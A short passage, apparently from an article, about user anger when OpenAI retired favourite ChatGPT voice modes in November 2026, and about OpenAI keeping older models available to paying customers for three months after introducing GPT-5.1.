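Offering a choice of voices creates a different problem when a company withdraws one. In November 2026, users were furious that OpenAI was retiring their favourite voice modes, according to TechRadar's *‘I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me’*. OpenAI had learned something from the GPT-5 backlash, and when it introduced GPT-5.1, it kept the previous models available to paying customers for three months and said it planned to follow a similar schedule in future. Such notice would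 not have satisfied everyone who wanted GPT-4o back, but it gives people time to try the new voice before they lose the old one.
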